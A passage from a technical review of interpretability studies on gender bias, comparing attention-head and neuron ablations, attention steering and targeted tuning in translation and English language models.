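| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% | 89.1% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 of 672 | 27.8% | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% | 92.8% |

In Italian, switching off four of TowerInstruct's attention heads turned about 266 of 358 feminine articles masculine, while only 34 masculine articles became feminine.

The number of heads varies because Manna and colleagues reported each flip rate at the point where the curve began to level off. They chose that point after seeing the results, which makes small differences between rows hard to interpret. The gap between GemmaX2 and TowerPlus is too large for that choice to explain. Both models started from Gemma2, yet in French, with almost the same number of heads switched off, GemmaX2 had nearly twice as many feminine flips. Their different training after Gemma2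 seems to have left TowerPlus less dependent on its highest-ranked heads.

### Flips and stereotypes

The flip rates also depend on the occupation. This table splits the Italian results by whether the job is associated with women or men.

| Model | Women, jobs associated with women | Women, jobs associated with men | Men, jobs associated with women | Men, jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
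| TowerInstruct | 69.3% | 78.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| GemmaX2 | 31.3% | 69.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| TowerPlus | 28.8% | 26.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

With the heads switched off, GemmaX2's translation of a female mechanic was more than twice as likely to become masculine as its translation of a female librarian. The pattern was the same in French and Spanish, where about 70% of translations became masculine for women in jobs associated with men, compared with about 26% for women in jobs associated with women. A learned association between librarians and women can apparently keep *la* more likely than the masculine article even without the heads. The same association would explain why 15.6% of translations became feminine for men in jobs associated with women, while none did for men in jobs associated with men.

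Stereotypes did much less to prevent masculine translations for women in TowerInstruct. With the four heads switched off, the model favored the masculine form for 69.3% of women even in jobs associated with women, so its general masculine default outweighed most occupational associations. TowerPlus showed almost no stereotype effect in either direction.

### Did the models lose the pronoun altogether?

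The flip rates can be roughly checked against the masculine prior, although Manna and colleagues do not make this comparison. If removing the heads erased all the model's information about the pronoun, the model would produce articles much as it does for "they", and the share of feminine articles that turned masculine would be close to the masculine prior.

TowerInstruct fits this prediction. In Italian, its feminine flip rate was 74.3% and its prior was 76.3%, and in French and Spanish the two figures were also within six points of each other. TowerPlus does not fit. Its Italian prior of 89.1% predicts more than three times as many flips as the 27.2% observed, so the gender of "she" probably still reached the article by other routes in most sentences. GemmaX2 falls between the two models.

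The check is rough because the figures come from different sentences. The prior covers all the "they" sentences and depends on the gender of the translated noun. The flip rates cover only pairs the model had translated correctly and depend on the article. A model's default could be weaker or stronger on those pairs than on the full set.

Another calculation avoids the prior. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ only in the pronoun, so a model with no information about the pronoun would write the same article in both. One of the two correct articles would flip and the other would not, and the feminine and masculine flip rates would add up to 100%. Any shortfall is the minimum share of pairs in which both articles stayed correct:

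pairs still correct ≥ 100% − feminine flips − masculine flips

For TowerInstruct in Italian, this gives 100 − 74.3 − 9.5, or 16.2%. Across the three languages, the minimum is 16% to 19% for TowerInstruct, 40% to 44% for GemmaX2 and 71% to 80% for TowerPlus. Even TowerInstruct therefore seems to have kept some information about the pronoun, which its feminine flip rate alone would not suggest. (The calculation assumes that the same heads were off for both sentences in a pair. The separate rankings for "he" and "she" may have produced somewhat different lists.)

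The surviving information may have travelled through lower-ranked heads, or through heads that pick up the gender indirectly from a word such as "was". Other parts of the model may also have taken over only once the usual heads were switched off. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another attention layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models often compensate for the loss of a single head too, but incompletely. When this happens, a flip rate understates how much the intact model relies on a head.

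### The heads correct a default that comes from elsewhere

The top-ranked heads reduce gender bias in the intact models, so removing them to make a system fairer would instead make it translate more women as men. Manna and colleagues describe the heads as part of a correction mechanism, in which the model overrides a masculine default only when it has explicit evidence.

The experiment does not show the source of that default, which could come from any of the parts still running. All the ablations used sentences with "he" or "she". Researchers could look for the source by switching off different parts of the model while it translates the "they" sentences and checking whether this lowers the masculine share. Switching off the cue-sensitive heads on those sentences would also show whether they affect the default.

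The stability of the masculine articles does not show that the models do not use "he", because *il* can remain the most likely article even after a head that supports it is switched off. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that other heads, or a mechanism spread across many parts of the model, may carry the masculine signal.

Language models also seem to have a default language, which they can override. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) identified the heads that help determine the target language and set them to zero in Gemma-3-12B. With 1% of its heads set to zero, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English, but the translations got worse. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is a strong default from training and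 that other languages depend on particular heads to override it.

The parallel makes the account of gender more plausible. But if damaging a model tends to bring out its defaults, many kinds of damage might cause a shift towards the masculine, including some that have nothing to do with pronouns. The closer the ablation came to removing only the pronoun's gender, the more strongly the result supports the account.

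### What setting a head to zero removes

A head's output usually has a part that stays the same across sentences and a part that varies with the input:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output for a sentence x is μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of sentences and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, which removes only δ(x).

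Setting a head's output to zero can give a different result for gender than replacing it with its average. Suppose a head adds 2.5 logits in favour of *la* when the pronoun is "she" and 0.5 when it is "he", an average of 1.5. In a sentence with "she", *la* leads by 2 logits in the intact model. Zeroing the head removes 2.5 and puts *il* ahead by 0.5, which counts as a flip. Replacing its output with the average removes only 1, so *la* stays ahead. Of the 2.5 logits that zeroing removes, 1.5 are an average push towards the feminine that does not depend on the pronoun in the sentence.

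Setting this head to zero in a sentence with "he" would widen the masculine form's lead by 0.5 and leave the translation's gender unchanged. A constant push toward the feminine form would therefore produce the same lopsided pattern that Manna and colleagues found. Their heads do attend to the pronoun, so the part of their output that varies with it is probably substantial, but zero ablation cannot separate that part from the constant part.

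Zeroing a head can also disturb the rest of the model. Later layers learned to work with the head's usual output, and they may never have received an output of zero in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that removing even an irrelevant head can disrupt later parts that do matter, and found zero ablation too aggressive for its purposes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends replacing a head's output with its mean to reduce this risk, though not eliminate it.

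The practical difference between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its average varies. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of mathematical word problems. Performance on those problems dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference well within the variation between runs. This gives some reassurance that zeros do not generally disturb the model much more than averages do, but it is less informative about a choice between two grammatical articles, where a constant shift in one logit can decide the outcome.

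Minimal pairs would allow a cleaner test, known as activation patching. Researchers could record a head's output in the "he" sentence and insert it at the same step in the "she" sentence, which would change the gender information and almost nothing else. Lasnier and colleagues used a version of this technique to find the heads they reported, but Manna and colleagues did not try it.

### Are random heads a fair comparison?

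Removing random heads shows that the effect does not come from removing just any four or twelve heads. This is a weak test, because most heads make little difference to most tasks. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 newer language models and found that, on average, more than 12% of heads were inactive on a given input. Zeroing those heads kept accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original.

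Random heads also tend to come from layers with little attention to the pronoun. In TowerInstruct, almost all the attention to the pronoun is in layers 8 to 20. On average, fewer than two of four heads drawn at random from its 32 layers would come from that range.

The same layers are also important for translation in general. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that Llama2, the model TowerInstruct is built on, needs to translate single words. They found them mainly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Knocking out these heads sharply reduced accuracy, whereas knocking out random heads changed it by less than 2%. TowerInstruct's most cue-sensitive heads are in layers 15 and 16. Zhang and colleagues single out other heads in those layers, such as head 12 in layer 15 and head 26 in layer 16, but a head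 can matter for translating sentences without mattering for isolated words.

A head may also serve several purposes. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes heads that match words in the source with words in the translation, whatever those words mean. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) switched off the ten heads that contributed most to translation in each of two language models. Both models then showed a weaker preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight target languages, so the heads had also been useful for telling the two apart.

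A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the cue-sensitive ones, as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) did when studying how models learn from examples in a prompt. An even stricter control would remove heads that give high weight to another source word, such as the verb. If removing those heads also turned *la* into *il*, the change would have to come from damage to translation in general.

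The masculine results are some evidence against that explanation. If the ablation had badly damaged the models' ability to translate, the probability of *il* should also have fallen in sentences with "he", because the models might have produced something other than an article. That probability hardly changed. But Manna and colleagues measured only the articles, not the quality of full translations, so they could have missed subtler damage. For instance, a model that could no longer identify which person the pronoun refers to would still write fluent Italian with masculine articles.

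### Three similar languages

Italian, French and Spanish are closely related, and all three put a short gendered article before the noun. Similar results across the three suggest that the findings do not depend on the quirks of one vocabulary, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of language. Ukrainian and Russian have no articles, so gender often appears first in the ending of the noun, which may be several tokens long. The method would need considerable changes to work for these two languages.

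All three models are also decoder-only. No one seems to have run a comparable ablation on the encoder heads that attend from occupations to pronouns in OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. The closest study of encoder-decoder models deals with a different translation problem.

### Changing attention instead of removing it

When English "it" refers to a lamp, a German translation needs the feminine pronoun *sie*, because *Lampe* is feminine. This is the reverse of the pilot sentence, where the pronoun determines the article and sometimes the noun. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with OPUS-MT for German and NLLB-200 for German and French. The researchers gave the models translations that differed only in the pronoun and counted how often the models scored the correct one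 highest.

They did not switch heads off. They fixed the share of attention that a head gave to the relevant word at a chosen value C and left the balance among the other words unchanged. To do this, they replaced the word's score before the softmax:

new score = ln( C / (1 − C) × S )

S is the sum of e^score over all the other words. For example, if S is 10 and C is 0.99, then e raised to the new score is 990, and the relevant word's weight is 990 / (990 + 10), or 0.99. If the word has several tokens, they split this weight equally.

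Each head had two main tests, with C set to 0.01 and 0.99. If accuracy falls at 0.01, the model was relying on the head's attention to that word, and if accuracy rises at 0.99, the model would benefit from more of that attention. An ablation can only reveal the reliance, not whether more attention would help.

Heads that attended strongly to the relevant words often had no effect on the translation. In OPUS-MT, six heads in the decoder's cross-attention stood out for attending to the English pronoun while the model was choosing the German one, but only two of them affected accuracy, one only weakly. In NLLB-200, a head in the last encoder layer clearly linked English pronouns to their nouns in both language directions, but changing its attention made no difference in either. Mąka and colleagues suppose that such heads serve other tasks.

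Other heads were underused. One encoder head in OPUS-MT paid little attention to the relevant noun, and forcing it to attend to that noun raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. Doing the same with a decoder head in NLLB-200 raised accuracy for German by 2 to 3 points.

The most influential head was in the last decoder layer of OPUS-MT and linked the German pronoun to the German noun. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the head's attention to the noun was almost zero and rose by more than 5 when it was almost complete. When Mąka and colleagues changed two helpful heads together, less than 30% of the combined gain overlapped, so their effects were partly separate.

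Given these results, the attention ranking used by Manna and colleagues will include some heads that have no influence and leave out others that do or could. The long flat stretches in GemmaX2's curves are what one would expect if several of its top-ranked heads had no influence.

Mąka and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent. Using 8,347 examples, they trained only the query and key parameters of one head at a time, so that it would attend to the right word without outside help. The table shows the results for OPUS-MT's most influential head, with BLEU scores for ordinary text in the last column.

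| Earlier sentences available | Original accuracy | Attention forced to 0.99 | Head tuned | BLEU before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 32.42 and 32.39 |
| One | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 34.40 and 34.50 |
| Three | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 34.59 and 34.58 |

(The first row covers only examples in which the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so its accuracy is not comparable with the others.)

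Tuning a single head raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points while barely reducing general translation quality. The fine-tuning on balanced sentences described earlier, by contrast, reduced quality unless the researchers took steps to prevent it. With three earlier sentences, however, tuning the head achieved less than half the gain from forcing the attention. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few examples in which the noun was far away.

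Manna and colleagues propose cue-sensitive heads as a target for reducing bias but have not tried to train them. The same training method could be used, with "she" and "he" as the words to attend to. It might help where a model fails to attend to the pronoun. It would do little where the model attends to the pronoun but gives its gender too little influence, because training the queries and keys changes which words a head attends to, not what it copies from them.

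### An early attempt with single neurons

Attempts to control gender inside a translation model predate most of this work. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied an English-Spanish LSTM trained on United Nations documents. They looked for neurons, single numbers in the encoder's vectors, whose values predicted a grammatical property of the Spanish word. They then changed those values, based on the neurons' averages for words with and without the property, and checked whether the translation changed as intended.

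Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. The best success rate was 37% for switching between singular and plural and 21% for switching gender, both with five neurons. Changing more neurons did not improve the result for gender. Bau and colleagues had hoped that such control might reduce stereotyped translations of words like "doctor" and "nurse". They conjecture that information about gender is spread more widely through the network than information about tense.

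The success rate of 21% on United Nations documents may also be low because a Spanish writer cannot change the gender of a thing or institution without choosing a different noun, and the paper's printed examples are of this kind. To make "questions" masculine, the model had to replace *cuestiones* with *temas*. For "the interested parties", it replaced *partes* with *partidos*, which usually means political parties or matches. Changing *la pilota* to *il pilota* in Italian takes only a different article, so the 21% figure is weak evidence of how hard it would be to control the gender of a pilot.

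## Gender and stereotype inside English language models

The heads that Manna and colleagues switched off in translation models help correct a masculine default, so the default must come from other parts of those models. Researchers have searched English language models for parts that produce a stereotype, such as those that make a model continue "The nurse said that" with "she" when nothing in the sentence gives the nurse's gender.

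These experiments test how a model completes English text, where it chooses a pronoun based on an occupation. To translate "The pilot said she was tired" into a language with gendered articles, which English lacks, a model has to use the pronoun to choose the article for "pilot". Some of the results likely carry over to translation, because TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 are general language models with further training and may have kept whatever links occupations with a gender. But none of the studies in this section tested that.

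### Passing a change through one part of the model

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In this case, the cause is a change to the model's input, and the intermediate step, like the aspirin, is a part of the model.

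For a sentence about a nurse, they measured the model's preference as a ratio:

y = P(he) / P(she)

In their worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4%, so y is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6

The researchers combine the two runs to measure how much of this effect passes through one part of the model. For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the sentence but give that part the value it had in the "man" run. For the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence but hold the part at its "nurse" value. If giving a part its "man" value raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1, or 0.5.

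The measure does not separate stereotype from correct knowledge about gendered words. "He" is the right pronoun for a man, so even a model with no stereotype about nurses should respond when "nurse" is changed to "man". If such a model had a ratio of 1 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man", its total effect would still be 12.1. A part of the model with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the stereotype, correct knowledge about the word "man", or both.

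To study neurons, Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man". The strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, which suggests that much of the gender association belongs to the word "nurse" itself. In translation, however, removing gender associations from OPUS-MT's occupation vectors barely changed its accuracy.

The attention-head experiments used WinoBias and Winogender sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model chooses between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should make no difference to a model without gender stereotypes, so this version of the test measures bias more directly. On the WinoBias sentences, the average total effect of changing the pronoun was 0.25 in the small GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 in an untrained copy of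 the small one.

They passed the change through a head by replacing its attention weights with those from the "he" sentence. In the small version, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, partly because many of the others had the opposite effect. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, one to the words after that person, and one to the other person.

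Heads like these could contribute to a translation error by linking a pronoun to the wrong person, but they would not explain a masculine default in sentences that mention only one person.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, did pass the change from "nurse" to "man" through single heads. They used the small GPT-2 and 5,083 sentences of the type "The nurse said that", and they replaced a head's whole output at the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun. They also tried two other ways of searching:

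- Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between parts and removes those that the model can lose without changing its preference between the pronouns.
- DiffMask+, their own method, considers all heads together. It learns which ones to replace so that the pronoun changes as much as possible while few heads and little else in the output change.

Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, but all three used the same sentences and the same substitution, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Most of the heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the test sentences and suggest that the late heads move gender information from the occupation to the end of the sentence. A head that does this would be as necessary for writing "he" after "man" as for writing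 "she" after "nurse".

### Scoring heads for bias

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, gave every head in BERT, an English language model that reads in both directions, a bias score. They started from an existing test called SEAT, which compares the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "emotional", with those of feminine and masculine words. A SEAT value of zero means that the stereotyped words are no closer to one gender than expected. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a number *m*, normally 1, and calculated how the size of the SEAT value would respond to a small change in it:

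bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂*m*

A positive score means weakening the head should reduce the bias. Of BERT's 144 heads, 45 had positive scores, though most scores were close to zero. The table shows the effect of switching heads off completely. Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower values are better.

| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
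|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off three heads did little harm to the model's text prediction but removed only about 10% of the measured bias. Switching off the other 42 as well reduced the bias no further and made the model much worse at predicting text.

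Yang and colleagues had used the SEAT test both to select the heads and to measure the effect of turning them off, so they repeated the experiment with a measure based on the probabilities of "he" and "she". Turning off ten heads lowered the association of women with arts and men with mathematics from 1.23 to 0.86, but left the association of women with family and men with careers at 1.39. Turning off all 45 raised the association with family and careers to 1.57.

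They also checked whether the high-scoring heads respond to stereotypes in real sentences. In one example, a head gave "women" an attention weight of 0.0167 when processing "emotional", but only 0.0073 to "men" when they swapped the words. Over 500 sentences, the weights in the high-scoring heads were significantly higher for the stereotyped version, with no significant difference in the other heads.

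A difference of this kind does not by itself show that a head is harmful. In translation, the cue-sensitive heads also give more weight to feminine words than to masculine ones, and they help the model get women's gender right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads may simply connect gendered words with other words, which helps the model work out whom a pronoun refers to.

### Parts that serve both stereotype and correct gender

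*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tests whether a model uses separate parts for stereotypes and for correct gender. Its test set pairs sentences such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where continuing with "she" relies on a stereotype, with ones such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "sister". Other sentences prompt the model to name the gender, as in "The sister identifies as", or give a first name or pronoun as the clue. The experiments used 6,992 examples and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

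For each type of sentence, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. Their method scores every connection between two parts. It multiplies the change that an altered sentence causes in the first part by an average gradient at the second, in the manner of integrated gradients. They then ran the circuit for one type of sentence on the other. These are the results for pronouns in Llama:

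| Circuit found with | Behaviour recovered on "nurse" sentences | Behaviour recovered on "sister" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" sentences | 89% | 87% |
| "Sister" sentences | 75% | 88% |

The stereotype circuit did the other task almost as well as the circuit made for that task. The two circuits shared 66% of the parts and 46% of the connections found in either one.

Some of this overlap probably arises because both circuits need the parts of the model that write "she" or "he". Other results support this explanation. On average, Llama's circuits for pronouns recovered 85% of the behaviour on sentences that called for a pronoun, but only 46% where the model had to write a word such as "female". The form of the answer therefore matters a great deal. An Italian article is another form, so a circuit that links "nurse" with "she" in English might do little to produce *l'infermiera*.

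Next, Veloso and Schütze looked for the neurons in the feed-forward blocks that contributed most to naming a gender from a stereotype, and set those neurons to zero. The table shows how often each model preferred the expected answer. The expected answer is the stereotypical one in the first and third rows and the correct one in the others.

| Model and sentences | Intact | 10 neurons off | 50 neurons off |
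|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotype | 78.8% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, correct gender | 100% | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| Olmo, stereotype | 77.5% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Olmo, correct gender | 98.9% | 97.3% | 93.4% |

With 50 neurons turned off, Llama chose the stereotypical answer much less often, which would count as a success on a test made up only of stereotyped sentences. But it now got the gender wrong, or left it out, in about one in ten sentences where a word made the gender clear. It also did not become more even-handed between men and women. Its choices of the gender opposite to the stereotype fell from 21.3% to 17.5%, while neutral answers such as "they" or "person" rose from 0% to 30%.

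The ablated neurons seem to strengthen gendered words in general, whether the gender comes from a stereotype or from a clue in the sentence. The ablation reduced stereotyped answers by more percentage points than correct ones, which could suggest that it affected mainly the stereotype, but a second test set, DiFair, makes that doubtful. DiFair has sentences with and without a clue to gender and measures the gap in probability between masculine and feminine words. A smaller gap is desirable only where there is no clue. In Llama, the gap shrank by about two-thirds in both cases, from 6.5 to 2.2 points without a clue and from 45.6 to 15.3 points with one. In Olmo, both gaps fell by roughly half.

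Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to reduce bias. They tested only English and fairly small models, and they ablated neurons rather than attention heads, so the same result has yet to be shown for heads in a translation model.

### When the text has already stated the pronoun

In the sentences about nurses, the occupation is the model's only clue to the pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to translation, in which the text states the pronoun. A short passage calls a technician "they", then mentions a customer as "she", and finally needs a pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." People make almost no errors on this task. In earlier work, adding the sentence about the customer lowered language models' accuracy by 34%.

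A model could choose "they" by binding the technician to their stated pronoun, "she" by repeating the most recent pronoun, or "he" by following the stereotype of technicians as men.

To test whether models use all three mechanisms internally, Trinley and colleagues searched the residual stream for a set of directions that carries each one. They copied the content along those directions from one passage into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected for that mechanism. In a first search for the best layer across six models, it did so in 62% to 100% of cases for binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for stereotype. All three mechanisms were therefore present in every model, and none was consistently the strongest.

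They then combined the three in a simple formula for the score of each possible answer *a*, which can be "he", "she" or "they":

score(*a*) = *w*_B [*a* = stated] + *w*_R [*a* = latest] + *w*_S [*a* = stereotypical]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights *w* are fitted to the model's behaviour. Across ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the formula's probabilities for the three pronouns were 91.5% to 99.5% similar to the models' own. Leaving out binding hardly changed the result and sometimes improved it, so Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

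The percentages are less decisive than they sound because they measure how similar two probability distributions are, not the share of answers the formula gets right. High values are easy to reach; stereotype alone scored 87% to 99%. The comparison also disadvantages binding, which has only one weight in total, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun.

The experiments on attention heads suggest that binding plays a larger role. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that carry the technician's own pronoun to the blank, then set them to zero and tested the model on 50 passages.

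| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 11 | 94% | 16% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 11 | 80% | 16% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 16 | 98% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29 | 88% | 30% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 23 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 11 | 100% | 96% |

Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. In Llama, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones, so the model probably uses many heads for the task. The translation models differed just as widely in how much they depended on a few heads.

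Heads that repeat the latest pronoun were harder to identify, but in Qwen2.5, switching off one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. This is the clearest case so far in which removing a head improved pronoun use. The result comes from one model and 50 passages, and the researchers did not report what else that head does.

Trinley and colleagues also conclude that binding and stereotype share one route, in which heads retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun, whether the pronoun comes from the text or from training. As part of the evidence, they found that the directions for binding and stereotype mostly succeeded and failed on the same passages, while those for recency followed a different pattern. If the conclusion is right, removing such a head would remove the stated pronoun along with the stereotype. The head experiment doesn't prove the conclusion. In the printed example,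 the text calls the technician "he", which is also the stereotypical pronoun, so a head could supply the right answer from either the text or training.

All these models are decoder-only. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) studied an encoder for Dutch, which still has feminine forms for some occupations. They trained a BERT model from scratch on a collection of books with about 26 million words. They then trained a classifier to separate the model's vectors for masculine words, such as *man*, from those for feminine words, such as *vrouw* ("woman"), and applied it to the vectors for occupations in short sentences like *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). They counted a classification as correct if it matched the gender of the sentence's subject.

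The vectors were correct in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that contradicted it. For women in occupations associated with men, accuracy was 83% when the occupation had a feminine ending, as in *directrice*, and 9% when it did not.

Klein and colleagues compare accuracies, but converting their figures for occupations without a feminine ending into the share of vectors on the feminine side gives a more striking result.

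| Occupation | Subject is a woman | Subject is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 9% | 7% |
| Associated with women | 60% | 60% |

The subject's gender made almost no difference. In translation, a model that behaved like this would have a Minimal Pair Accuracy close to zero.

The finding concerns one way of reading the vectors, not the model's output. The classifier learned from words that are always masculine or feminine, so it may miss the gender of a particular plumber if the model stores it in another form or only in the vector for "woman". The model is also small, and its training task, predicting hidden words, seldom requires it to mark a plumber as a woman. Marking gender is more useful in a translation encoder, because the decoder needs it to choose the article. Costa-jussà and colleagues found information about the person's gender in the vectors for occupations in their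 translation models. The Dutch result shows that an encoder that reads in both directions does not necessarily use an earlier or later cue.

### What it would take to identify a gender head

Several of these studies label heads by role, such as biased heads or heads that copy a pronoun. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asks what evidence such a label requires and distinguishes four kinds. The table applies them to a hypothetical gender head in an English-Italian model and adds a control for each.

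| Evidence | Test of the head | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switching it off changes *la pilota* to *il pilota* | Other heads from the same layer don't have this effect |
| Decodability | A classifier can read the pronoun's gender from its output | It also works for occupations absent from its training |
| Repair | Restoring its normal output brings back *la* | Restoring a different head does not |
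| Transfer | Its output from a "he" sentence about a farmer makes the pilot masculine | Its output from a "she" sentence about a farmer does not |

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. No head passed all four tests, but one in Qwen2.5 seemed to handle calculations with clock times. Switching off a group of five heads that included it did serious damage. The head's own output contained readable information about the task, and restoring that output at the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

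The head failed a transfer test. Quirke took its output from a prompt that asked for addition and inserted it into one that asked for subtraction, which made the addition answer about 3.4 times as probable. But inserting the output from another subtraction prompt made the same kind of wrong answer about 3.8 times as probable, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

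A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the role being tested. Quirke ran the full test for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and could confirm only in limited settings that the method detects a state known to be transferable. Gender may also be easier to transfer than an arithmetic operation because it is simpler information.

In translation, Manna and colleagues have tested necessity, mostly for groups of heads, but none of the other three. In English, Chintam and colleagues came closer to a transfer test by inserting a head's output from a sentence about a man into one about a nurse. But they lacked the control of inserting the head's output from "The secretary said that". That output should leave the nurse's "she" in place, and if it didn't, the head would be carrying more than gender.

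A head that passed all four tests might still not be specific to the pronoun, because a head that also carried the association between nurses and women would behave the same way on those tests. Sentences in which the pronoun contradicts the stereotype, or is "they", can distinguish the two kinds of head.

### Removing parts or retraining them

On this evidence, removing heads is not a sound remedy for gender bias. Parts of the model that favour the stereotype also help it choose the correct gender, and the benefits of removing them were small, inconsistent or limited to one model. A developer trying it would have to test sentences that state a gender as well as stereotyped ones, because the damage appears only when the gender is stated.

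Targeted tuning changes what parts of a model do without removing them. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, updating only certain parts of the model. The table gives the results relative to the original model. The last three columns show improvements, so a negative value means the model got worse.

| Parts trained | Rise in perplexity | Correct gender agreement | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias |
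|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 44.2% | 1.2% | −1.4% | 4.6% |
| Last four attention layers | 12.6% | −1.2% | −0.2% | 4.2% |
| Ten random heads | 17.0% | 0.2% | −0.2% | 1.9% |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | 16.6% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 17.5% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Training the whole model did by far the most harm, as measured by perplexity. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias both measure how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences. With the heads from DiffMask+, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference.

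The most encouraging result is on gender agreement, which tests whether a model prefers a correct form such as "herself" for a woman. Tuning the selected heads reduced stereotyping on CrowS-Pairs while preserving this ability, but ablating neurons in Llama and Olmo did not do both.

The case for choosing the heads carefully is weaker. Training ten random heads raised perplexity about as much as training the selected ones, and it improved the model's WinoBias results slightly more. Training the last four attention layers improved WinoBias results the most and raised perplexity the least, though it made gender agreement slightly worse. Whether searching for the right heads was worthwhile therefore depends on which measure of bias one trusts.

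The more relevant precedent for translation is the single head that Mąka and colleagues tuned in OPUS-MT. Their method requires a correct word for the head to attend to, such as a stated "she" or "he". A sentence without a pronoun has no such word, so a developer who wanted to reduce stereotypes would first have to decide what the model should write.
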